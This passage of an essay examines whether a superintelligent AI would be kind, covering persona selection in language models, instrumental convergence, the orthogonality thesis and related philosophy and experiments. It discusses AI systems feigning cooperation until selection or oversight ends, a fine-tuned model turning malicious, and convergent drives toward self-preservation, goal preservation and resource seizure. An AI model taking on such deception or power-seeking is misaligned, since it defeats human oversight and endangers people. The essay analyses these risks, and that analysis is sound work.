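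*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder who wants tame dogs can choose the tamest puppies in every generation and keep doing so when conditions change, and dogs did become friendly. This seems a closer comparison, since developers also select for what they want. But breeders often get traits they didn't want as well, such as the breathing trouble of dogs bred for flat faces. Breeders have also always been much more intelligent than their dogs, and a dog that understood how the breeder chose could act tame until the choosing was over.

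According to *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will literally undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Which traits are favoured depends largely on who does the selecting. As long as companies and their customers decide which systems to copy, they will presumably favour ones that are, or seem, useful and obedient. Systems that could copy themselves without permission would face different selection pressures.

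Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training and evolution differ, but they think the differences make things worse. They argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that human love and friendship depended on the conditions in which our ancestors evolved, where they had to cooperate, compete and find mates in small groups. AIs instead learn by imitating text and solving artificial problems. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to develop love the way our ancestors did. But a system that learns to imitate billions of pages of human writing, much of it about love and friendship, might acquire something similar in another way.

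Another argument for pessimism depends on the assumption that training picks among possible goals at random. It holds that a superintelligence will probably have a goal that is terrible for us, because such goals vastly outnumber the ones we would like. Without that assumption, their number doesn't make a terrible goal likely, just as the infinitely many wrong answers to 17 × 24 don't make a calculator likely to give one. Bostrom claimed only that almost any goal is possible, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay, although he also thought a machine with the goal of calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

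Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument than the counting argument. It builds on their claim that intelligent systems converge on accurate beliefs but not on the same goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lower a model's score, but wrong goals don't lower the score as long as the model behaves well in training, so training may not correct them. That explains how a bad goal could survive, but not how often training would produce one, and we can't learn that from evolution or breeding.

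### Goals copied from people

Bostrom's second suggestion was that a machine made from a human template might inherit human motives. He was thinking of whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a person's brain in detail and run it on a computer. If we knew the person well, we would have a good idea of what the emulation wanted. It might keep some of those motives even after engineers made it superintelligent, but Bostrom warned that the scanning or the later improvements could easily corrupt them. To forecast its goals this way, we would need to know the person's original values and how each change affected them.

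No one has emulated a human brain, but language models learn from human writing, which is a much looser kind of copying. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describe how this copying might work. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of documents. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, the model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. It thus learns to simulate many characters. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward some answers in conversations with users and penalize others. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant.

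If they are right, we can forecast a model's goals by asking what kind of character would give the answers that the developers rewarded. This explains a surprising result. When researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it also began to talk about harming humans and taking over the world. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably malicious, and the model may have learned to play that kind of person. When the researchers changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers didn't make the model malicious in general, because writing insecure code for someone who wants it is just following instructions.

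Researchers have also examined the internal activity of a model that went wrong in this way. They found a pattern that was stronger after the training and that controlled how badly the model behaved. The same pattern occurs when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training drew on a representation of such characters that the model already had.

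The Assistant can inherit motives from fiction about machines as well as from people. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips. But a machine that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, including Bostrom's paper, and the example was presumably in the model's training data.

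Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the model only simulates the character, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant when that is useful. Programs that learned chess only by playing against themselves became better than any human, so training by reward can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any human characters. But a language model already has a large stock of characters when post-training starts, and adapting one of them is probably easier than developing new goals from nothing.

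One experiment by Marks and colleagues is hard to fit into either picture. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's task. Heads means working out a probability with dice, which the model tends to choose, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply, which it tends to refuse. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, in which the tasks varied and the coin's sides were swapped, it gave the outcome it preferred a much higher probability, while the same model before post-training was usually close to even. So the Assistant's preferences affected words that were supposed to be the user's. The character may have leaked into the rest of the model, or the model may have acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. Marks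 and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

They also expect longer post-training to make models less like the pre-trained ones, so goals copied from text could become a worse guide to their goals. Training on tasks unlike anything people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories at once, might have the same effect. They hadn't noticed their approach working less well in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

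Extending it to a superintelligence raises another problem. If Campbell's verdict on Vinge's story was right, the training text contains no convincing examples of such a mind, only humans and superintelligent characters invented by humans. A model that became far more capable than any of them would have to extend its character beyond anything it had read, and we don't know how it would do that.

Even a faithful copy of human motives might be dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei agrees that models inherit humanlike motives from pre-training, and uses this to argue that they won't inevitably seek power. Yet he lists several ways a model's character could go badly wrong. A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too. It might take a moral idea to an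 extreme and decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. None of these failures requires alien goals, and human motives themselves include cruelty and the desire to dominate. Knowing that a machine's motives resemble human ones therefore narrows the forecast much less than it may appear.

### Means that most goals share

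Bostrom's remaining suggestion requires the least knowledge of the agent. Some things are useful for almost any purpose, so we may be able to predict that an agent will want them even if we know nearly nothing about its final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent that chooses rationally has a reason to acquire some means $M$ towards its goal $G$ if

$$\bigl[P(G\mid M)-P(G\mid \text{not }M)\bigr]\,V > C$$

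where $V$ is how much the agent values reaching the goal and $C$ is what the means costs it, measured on the same scale. If a backup computer raises a machine's chance of finishing its count of the sand on Boracay from 60 to 90 per cent, the machine should get one unless it costs more than 30 per cent of the value of finishing. Nothing in this calculation depends on the goal being about sand. Whenever the inequality holds for a wide range of goals, we can predict that the agent will want $M$ without knowing which goal it has. Greater intelligence makes the prediction more reliable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that $M$ would help.

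Bostrom applies this to survival first. A machine can't count sand after someone has dismantled it, so it has a reason to avoid being dismantled even if it doesn't value its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its present goal. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to build tiny titanium cubes. It wouldn't choose to care about friendship or justice instead, because that wouldn't produce more cubes. Intelligence, better technology and resources are also useful for most goals.

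Each of these predictions has exceptions, many of which Bostrom describes. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because one of its goals is to become more compassionate. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI may have preferences about what it wants, so its goals could shift as it gets smarter, though they expect the changes to be strange. More intelligence also isn't always useful. For example, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

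The inequality shows that the predictions also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. A system whose only goal concerns its next answer gains nothing by surviving past that answer. Giving an agent a modest goal offers less protection than it seems to. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count, using more resources each time to become slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a downside or it had something better to do.

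The agent's options also matter. Collecting resources is pointless for an agent that can't turn them into anything it wants, and one that starts late may find that others have taken everything. Bostrom's boldest predictions, such as unlimited expansion into space, are about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He concedes that we don't fully understand how other powerful agents would change its calculations. Rivals and laws raise $C$, and an agent that expects others to punish it for seizing something may prefer to buy it. Even when the thesis applies fully, we can infer from it only that the agent will want resources, not how it will try to get them.

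Amodei objects to a stronger argument that people have built on this thesis, which is that developers will train AIs on a wide variety of tasks, power will help with nearly all of them, and the AIs will therefore learn to seek power in general. He thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof and assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He is right that having an incentive isn't the same as acting on it. A programmer could probably fix a bug more reliably if she first took control of the company, but that plan doesn't occur to her. A model that has learned to program by imitating programmers may not produce that plan either.

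However, this is reassuring only as long as AIs work roughly as people do. Resources and freedom from interference are useful to an agent whatever its psychology. Developers also want AIs that can complete longer and harder tasks, and if they reward results without looking closely at how the AI got them, they will reward it for finding effective means. Amodei considers misaligned goals a real risk, though he doesn't think they are inevitable or that we can show from first principles that they are even probable. He also thinks an AI could become power-hungry simply by picking up that kind of personality. The thesis is most reliable for an agent that plans far ahead, chooses its actions for their results and faces few people who can stop it.

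An agent that does not care about people might still treat us well for a long time if doing so serves its goals. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which can calculate the most digits by promoting human welfare. It would destroy us as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more. Until then, its observable behaviour would be the same as that of a machine that cared about people.

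## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence brings goodness

A machine that helped people only because this let it calculate more digits of pi would worry us less if greater intelligence also made it care about them. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, call the link between better performance and better morals an unspoken assumption, but some philosophers have argued for it openly. Their main argument has three premises:

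1. There are moral truths.
2. A more intelligent mind finds more of them.
3. Grasping a moral truth moves a mind to act on it.

Therefore a more intelligent mind acts better.

Moral realists believe that there are moral truths, and most also believe that these truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. Moral anti-realists deny this. J. L. Mackie, one of the best-known anti-realists, thought that moral claims, like claims about unicorns, are meant to describe the world but always fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that he believed an objective good would make everyone who knew of it pursue it, and that he found such a thing too strange to exist. If Mackie is right, a superintelligence has no moral truths to discover and the argument fails. The superintelligence might still behave well, but we would need some other reason to expect it to.

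### Would a more intelligent mind find the moral truths?

Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) describes two defences of the claim that a superintelligence would be moral. Müller and Cannon argue that it would surpass us at every kind of reasoning, including moral reasoning. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it should notice that making paperclips forever is not worthwhile. Peter Railton, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's needs may depend on each other. If he is right, a system that becomes very intelligent will normally develop moral abilities too, though he doesn't claim that it must.

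A similar argument uses mathematics. We expect a superintelligence to know calculus, even though nobody can see or touch a mathematical truth. A brilliant mind could reject evolution, but we expect a superintelligence to accept it because it would reason well about everything. According to this argument, there is no obvious reason why its reasoning would fail only in ethics.

One answer is that moral mistakes are harder to detect. An engineer who gets the calculus wrong will contradict herself or build a bridge that falls down. Someone who believes that only left-handed people's pain matters can be consistent and predict events as well as anyone else. Intelligence helps people make their moral beliefs consistent, but there may be many consistent sets, and which one a thinker reaches may depend on the beliefs he started with. A superintelligence could certainly learn what humans consider right,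 because that only requires predicting humans. It is much less clear whether it would also find moral truths that hold for everyone.

People on both sides also cite famous scientists. Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany, including Einstein, were Jewish and had reasons to leave unrelated to their intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong lists counterexamples such as Philipp Lenard, a physicist who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme. These examples don't show how common either kind of scientist is.

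### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that knowing what is good is enough to make people do it (one ethics textbook reprints this part as *The Socratic Paradox*). He thinks knowledge is "a noble and commanding thing", but says most people believe that pleasure, anger, love or fear can drag a man away from what he knows is best, as if his knowledge were a slave.

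Socrates' argument starts from the assumption that things are good if they bring pleasure and bad if they bring pain, counting later effects as well. Since pleasure and goodness are then the same, a man who drinks too much tonight can't have chosen one over the other. He must have chosen a small pleasure now that brings a larger pain tomorrow. Socrates thinks he did so because near things look bigger than distant ones. The man lacks the "art of measurement" that would correct for distance, so his mistake is a kind of ignorance.

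Even if Socrates' argument is right about drinkers, it relies on a desire the drinker already has. He wants a pleasant life, and measuring pleasure and pain better helps him get one. A torturer who measured perfectly would know exactly how much his victim was suffering, but the argument gives him no reason to care.

David Hume concluded that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. A patient who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection will take it only if she wants to be cured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is probably still the dominant view, and some moral realists hold it too. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau disagree, and think that a woman who comes to believe she should keep a promise can be moved by that belief alone. A separate essay, *Moral Motivation*, adds that Hume's view seems obvious only because people illustrate it with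 neutral beliefs, such as the belief that a train is about to leave, while beliefs about what is good might work differently.

Even if Nagel and Shafer-Landau are right, the motive may be weak. A man who believes he should give more to charity may feel a slight pull to do so and buy a new coat instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers today generally reject the idea that moral motives always override other motives. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that they do so often enough to improve what the mind does.

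Some philosophers accept motivational internalism, which *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines as the view that anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong must have at least a minimal motivation not to steal. Externalists deny this and point to the amoralist, who might be an ethics professor who writes excellent papers and gives good advice but doesn't care at all about doing what is right.

Dung discusses an argument by Olle Häggström that a superintelligence must be moral if internalism is true and there are moral truths it can know. Dung replies that internalists can accept that the professor could exist. They would just say that she isn't making a real moral judgement when she calls stealing wrong, perhaps because she doesn't fully mean the word. So internalism allows for a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, though an internalist would say the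 machine wasn't sincere.

I think this reply shows that "grasp" is ambiguous. If grasping a moral truth means being able to work out the right answer, a more intelligent mind will probably grasp more moral truths, but it may not care about them. If grasping a moral truth includes caring about it, intelligence alone may not be enough. A defender could insist that anyone who fully understood pain would want to stop it. Bostrom accepts that this might be true, but replies that a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever else full understanding requires.

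Philosophers are divided on these premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Forty-one per cent supported internalism and 45 per cent supported externalism. If support for realism and support for internalism were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

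### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom designed the orthogonality thesis so that it wouldn't depend on Hume's claim that beliefs can't motivate without a desire. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and he leaves open whether a fully *rational* agent would also be moral. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, he argues, an agent might have desires strong enough to outweigh them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire.

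He says that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, but adds "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". It is hard to see how a machine could become intelligent if it wanted to be much less efficient, or wanted to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Other goals are too complicated for any agent to pursue effectively, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.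 For machines that humans could build, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence places very little constraint on their goals.

His argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that does about as well as any agent could at earning whatever reward we specify. Nobody could build it, because it would need infinite computing power. But suppose AIXI had some goal and tried to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks no intelligent machine could have that goal must believe that even AIXI would fail, and that a human society would fail even with a million years, vast resources and a strong reason to try.

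Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. An ordinary machine with any goal could query the oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who rejects the thesis has to say that nobody could build such an oracle.

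Someone who accepts the argument from moral knowledge could reply that the oracle would be intelligent enough to be moral, and so would refuse to help a murderer. But predicting consequences doesn't seem to require approving of them. A weather model can forecast where a cloud of poison gas will drift, whoever released it. A superintelligent oracle would be very different from a weather model, so the comparison doesn't prove Armstrong right. Still, his opponents need to explain why forecasting would start to require a conscience at some level of ability.

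### Possible combinations and likely ones

Showing that a combination of intelligence and goals is possible doesn't establish how often it would occur, which depends on how developers train AIs. For the same reason, even if terrible goals outnumber good ones, AIs wouldn't necessarily be more likely to have terrible goals.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some people who worry about AI confuse what is possible with what is likely. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that almost any motives could in theory accompany high intelligence. At other times they write as if they had shown that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice, and that friendly AI is therefore extremely unlikely. The post presents a middle position as plausible, which is that AI may well turn out unfriendly and we should be careful until we are confident that it won't.

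Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports only the modest claim that possible designs include both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. It says the thesis doesn't imply which of them researchers would want to build. The thesis contradicts the view that kindness is inevitable, for example because any machine built to make paperclips would eventually decide that paperclips are stupid and start valuing all sapient life. It doesn't contradict Railton, who could be right that most superintelligences would acquire moral abilities, even if some wouldn't.

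*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolution never separated intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely. But it gives no reason to expect the values to be good, since a wolf's values also shape what it learns, and those values harm sheep.

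### Would a consistent mind become an ethical one?

Another argument that intelligence brings goodness appeals to consistency. Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires us to be moral, and Christine Korsgaard defends a modern version in which anyone who acts on a consistent policy is committed to ethics. If so, an intelligent agent would be ethical just by being consistent. Allan Gibbard objected that someone like the Roman emperor Caligula could consistently try to cause as much suffering as possible.

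Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He isn't confused about the calendar, and he knows he will hate the agony when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis infer that a superintelligence would give up such a preference, and would give up the goal of making paperclips for the same reason.

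But the man hasn't missed any facts, and he may be very good at getting what he wants. So Bostrom can agree that the man is irrational but deny that he is unintelligent. Critics who define intelligence to include sensible preferences have assumed what they were trying to prove.

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays could be so good at getting what he wants. He uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who has the same indifference. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to hire thugs to drag her to hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. Petersen thinks she is more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Bostrom expects intelligent agents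 to keep their goals stable, so by his standard Hortense is planning badly.

Petersen builds a longer argument on this, starting from the fact that most goals are vague. A company that tells a machine to make as many paperclips as possible hasn't said whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

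Petersen argues that a machine can learn a new final goal by using coherence as its standard, adjusting its beliefs and its vague goals until they fit together. He is replying to the objection that such learning seems impossible because it requires a standard. According to the objection, any reason for changing a final goal must come from a deeper goal, which was the real final goal all along, and a change made for no reason isn't learning. Petersen thinks people also adjust their goals this way, and gives the example of Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money and is better for it.

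To be coherent, the machine's plans have to fit with those of its future selves. But software can copy itself, so there is no clear difference between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that the machine would treat both as continuing its project. It would then see that it is itself continuing a project begun by the people who built it. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it would make useful ones and leave some people alive to use them. And since its builders' goals are connected to other people's, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethics is.

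The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the move from sharing goals with descendants to sharing goals with builders. A machine has an obvious reason to want its descendants to share its goals, since they will then help achieve them. It has no such reason to adopt its builders' goals. A woman may know why her parents wanted her to take over the family bakery and still become a dentist without being inconsistent. Petersen could reply that she already has a goal of her own, while his machine is still working out what its goal is. That does make the builders' intentions relevant, but only as evidence about what "paperclip" means. Even a machine that gave some weight to everyone's goals could make its plans coherent by ignoring the goals that got in the way.

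Petersen admits that his argument wouldn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify completely, such as making copies of one exactly described piece of metal. He also notes that a chain of plausible steps is less plausible than any one of them, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. If the argument has six independent steps, each would need to be about 82 per cent likely to give that figure, and I would rate the step about builders much lower.

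### Why do people get kinder, and would an AI?

On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that at least some people become kinder as they learn more and reflect on themselves. They think this is a fact about humans and wouldn't hold for minds in general. In their example of an AI that makes titanium cubes, greater intelligence would only make it better at making cubes.

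*Orthogonality*, also from If Anyone Builds It, explains why such a mind is possible. Its example starts with someone who has to sell enormous numbers of titanium cubes to feed her family. She can work out the best way to make them, and she won't stop because cubes are boring. A mind with no family to feed could do the same calculations and act on them directly. It would plan just as well and have no more reason to stop than she does. It could also work out which actions are most moral and get top marks in an ethics exam, but it would still choose its actions by how many cubes they will produce.

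The essay makes the same point with imaginary birds who feel that the number of stones in a nest ought to be prime. We can work out whether thirteen is prime as well as they can, but that doesn't make us care how many stones are in a nest. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence could see human morality the way we see the birds' rule. A moral realist will object that cruelty, unlike having nine stones in a nest, really is wrong. But even if the realist is right, the AI might know that cruelty is wrong and not care.

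Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people change by distinguishing first-order preferences, about what someone wants, from second-order preferences, about what they want to want. A short-tempered father may want to shout at his children and also wish he were patient. If he becomes more patient over the years, it is partly because he already wanted to be. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's second-order preferences to be strange too. An AI that liked both cubes and spheres might want to like only cubes, and that change would not benefit humans.

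Dung adds that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goals but, like the cube-maker, have no motive to change them. One objection is that people do change their goals. He replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they never revise. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers still feel hungry but are willing to starve for a cause. His other reply is that training may fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning. Developers can train a system to score well on almost any reward they specify, and some systems that play video games have learned to circle forever because that earned points. But he admits that nobody knows whether we could train a system with much broader abilities on such a wide variety of rewards. It is also disputed whether a system trained on a reward comes to want that reward.

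This reasoning works best for an agent with one clear goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to have "a giant mix of weird and sometimes-competing drives". The cube-maker can judge any change to its goals by counting cubes, but an agent that wants cubes, praise and human company has no single measure. If its goals are vague, it doesn't know exactly what to protect. Bostrom suggests this may be why people often seem happy to let their values drift.

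An agent that thinks about what it wants could become kinder, especially if it cared about people to begin with. If language models take on human characters from their training text, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah believe, they might also take on the wish to be a better person. But the agent might instead decide that its concern for people didn't fit with its other goals. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* also raises the possibility that conflicts between its goals would leave a superintelligence unable to act at all.

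Vagueness can also be dangerous. One method Petersen discusses is for a machine to average over its guesses about what its goal is:

$$\bar U(w)=\sum_{U}P(U\mid w)\,U(w)$$

Here $w$ is a way the world could turn out, $U$ is one possible interpretation of the goal, $U(w)$ is how good the world would be on that interpretation, and $P(U\mid w)$ is the probability that the interpretation is correct. Suppose the machine assigns a one-in-a-million probability that paperclips 20 nanometres long count. The metal in one 3-centimetre clip would make over a billion billion of them. If every clip that counts is worth the same, making tiny clips looks more than a trillion times better than making useful ones, so the machine makes tiny clips even though it is nearly certain they are worthless.

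Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent with vague or conflicting goals isn't guaranteed to be kind. Their stronger claim, that such an agent would change in some strange direction, depends on their view that training produces strange drives.

### What each position predicts about a much smarter mind

If the argument from moral knowledge is right and moral motives usually outweigh others, two rival countries could build superintelligences for opposite purposes and both machines would end up with the same moral goals. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if there are objective values, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. But the paper also says that moral agents have free will and deserve blame when they break moral rules, which implies that even a genuine moral agent might behave badly.

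If Bostrom, Armstrong and Dung are right, the two machines could agree on every fact, including what humans consider moral, and still have different goals. Each would give excellent answers to moral questions, but we could learn little about its goals from those answers. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider whether an intelligent machine might still treat people well because it benefited from doing so, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition or because it valued human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that none of these is both likely and sufficient unless designers deliberately bring it about.

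According to Petersen's argument, a machine with a vague, complicated goal would look to its builders' intentions and then to everyone else's, while a machine with a simple, exact goal would pursue it at our expense.

Internalists who believe only in a minimal moral motive should predict that a superintelligence that sincerely judged killing to be wrong would have some reluctance to kill, though perhaps very little. That might be enough to save us if the machine would lose almost nothing by sparing us, as might be the case if it had the resources of many planets. The reluctance would be much less likely to save us while the machine had only the Earth's resources and we were using the land, metal and energy it wanted.

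## Experiments on how people predict and judge minds abler than their own

Most people who wonder whether a smarter being would be kind form an expectation much as they would about a new neighbour or boss, rather than starting from metaethics. Psychologists and economists have tested how well these everyday methods work when the other person is more able than the one judging, and have studied what people expect of minds far more able than any human.

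### Imagining oneself, and reasoning from goals

One everyday way to predict how people will react is to imagine being in their place. A manager who wants to know how an employee will take being passed over for promotion can imagine being passed over herself and predict that he will feel the same. She needs no theory of psychology, but her prediction will be good only if he resembles her.

Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House showed in 1977 how far people generalize from their own case. They asked students to walk around campus wearing a board that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed thought over 60 per cent of other students would agree too, while those who refused thought only about a third would. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later argued that a student who knows nothing else about her fellow students is right to treat her own choice as some evidence of theirs, because she is one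 of them. This argument doesn't carry over to an artificial mind, since no human is a sample of that kind of mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described another method, which he called the intentional stance. The predictor works out what an agent wants and what information it has, then expects it to do whatever serves those wants given that information. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Its opponent assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, looks for its best move, and expects it to play that move. She can do this without imagining what it is like to be a computer.

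This method also has limits. The predictor has to find the best move herself, so by Vinge's principle she will often be wrong about an abler agent's moves. She also has to know what the agent wants. If she imagines herself in the agent's place, she uses her own goals, which may differ from the agent's.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of this mistake comes from biology. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards and some other biologists argued that animals hold back from breeding so that their population won't outgrow its food supply. They reasoned that groups that bred freely would starve and be replaced by groups that showed restraint. But within any group, the animals that hold back leave fewer offspring than the others, so restraint tends to disappear unless selection between groups is very strong.

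Michael Wade made selection between groups very strong in an experiment with flour beetles, published in 1976. Every 37 days he counted the adults in a large number of separate laboratory populations. He founded the next round from the populations with the fewest adults in one set, and from those with the most in another. The populations responded within three or four rounds, and those selected for fewer adults became small. In follow-up tests, Wade traced the differences partly to cannibalism, not just to restraint, since flour beetles eat eggs and young of their own species. He also found changes in the number of eggs, body weight and speed of development.

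Yudkowsky thinks the biologists looked for a solution they would find attractive, and didn't think of eating other families' young because a decent person wouldn't consider it. This is his interpretation, and Wynne-Edwards had also drawn on many observations of wild animals. Natural selection isn't a mind, let alone an abler one, but the example still shows how reasoning from the goal can help. Someone who asks only what would leave fewer adults can list laying fewer eggs, growing up more slowly and eating the young. She may not know which will happen, but her dislike of cannibalism won't make her leave it out.

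### Playing against abler people

Economists have studied prediction with games in which a good choice depends on how many steps ahead the other player thinks. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta had pairs of students each pick a whole number from 11 to 20 and gave each student that many tokens. A student whose number was exactly one below the other's got 20 extra tokens, and if both picked the same number, each got 10 extra.

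A player who doesn't think about her opponent will pick 20. A player who expects this will pick 19, for a total of 39 tokens. Someone who expects 19 will pick 18, and so on down to 11, where neither player can gain by changing. Each step down takes one more round of reasoning about the other player.

In Alaoui and Penta's model, a player stops when another round of reasoning seems more trouble than it is worth. If she can manage $\hat k$ steps and believes her opponent will take $\kappa$ steps, she takes

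$$k=\min(\hat k,\ \kappa+1)$$

Suppose Ana can take at most three steps. If her opponent takes one step and picks 19, she needs only two, so she picks 18 and wins the bonus. If her opponent takes six steps and picks 14, she would need seven, so she picks 17 and gets no bonus. She would pick the same number against an opponent who takes sixty steps in a longer version of the game, because differences in her opponents' ability beyond her own limit can't affect her choice.

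Alaoui and Penta divided the students into two groups and told them which group their opponent came from. In some sessions they grouped students by whether they studied sciences or humanities, and in others by their results on a reasoning test. In some rounds they raised the bonus from 20 tokens to 80. Students tended to reason further when the bonus was larger, and those in the more sophisticated group took fewer steps of reasoning against opponents from the other group, as the model predicts.

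David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested the same question with a different game. Students first took a test of abstract reasoning. They then played in threes, each choosing a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70 per cent of the group's average won a prize. If players who don't think ahead choose 50 on average, a player who thinks $k$ steps ahead will choose roughly

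$$50\times 0.7^{k}$$

which is 35 for one step, about 25 for two and about 17 for three. If everyone reasoned without limit, they would all choose 0. The same three students played ten rounds, and each knew whether the others had scored in the top or the bottom half on the test.

The higher scorers chose lower numbers and won more. Gill and Prowse then estimated how many steps ahead the students were thinking. The higher scorers thought further ahead when their opponents were also high scorers, but the lower scorers thought the same number of steps ahead on average, whatever their opponents' ability. So being told that they faced abler people didn't help the lower scorers predict what those people would do, although they could have used it to predict that they would probably lose.

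These results could mean that the lower scorers couldn't think further ahead, or that they didn't bother because they expected to lose. The players in both experiments were students, so the gap between the groups was tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. Alaoui and Penta's game also gives someone who knows she is outclassed a safe choice that requires no prediction, and such a choice may not exist outside the laboratory. Picking 20 guarantees her 20 tokens, three more than Ana got by trying to outthink an opponent she couldn't follow.

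### Recognizing superior skill

The students in these games were told who was abler. People who have to judge this for themselves may get it wrong. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a grammar test and asked how well they had done. The lowest-scoring quarter averaged around the tenth percentile but thought they were above the sixtieth.

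Critics have replied that a gap like this can be partly statistical. Test scores contain luck, so the lowest scorers will include people who did worse than usual, and most people rate themselves as a little above average whatever their skill. These objections have some force, but the next part of the experiment is harder to explain statistically. A few weeks later, Kruger and Dunning gave the lowest and highest scorers five other students' tests to mark. The lowest scorers marked them less accurately, and seeing better answers than their own did not lower their opinion of their performance. The highest scorers had assumed that other people found the test as easy as they did, so they raised their opinion of themselves after seeing the other students' answers.

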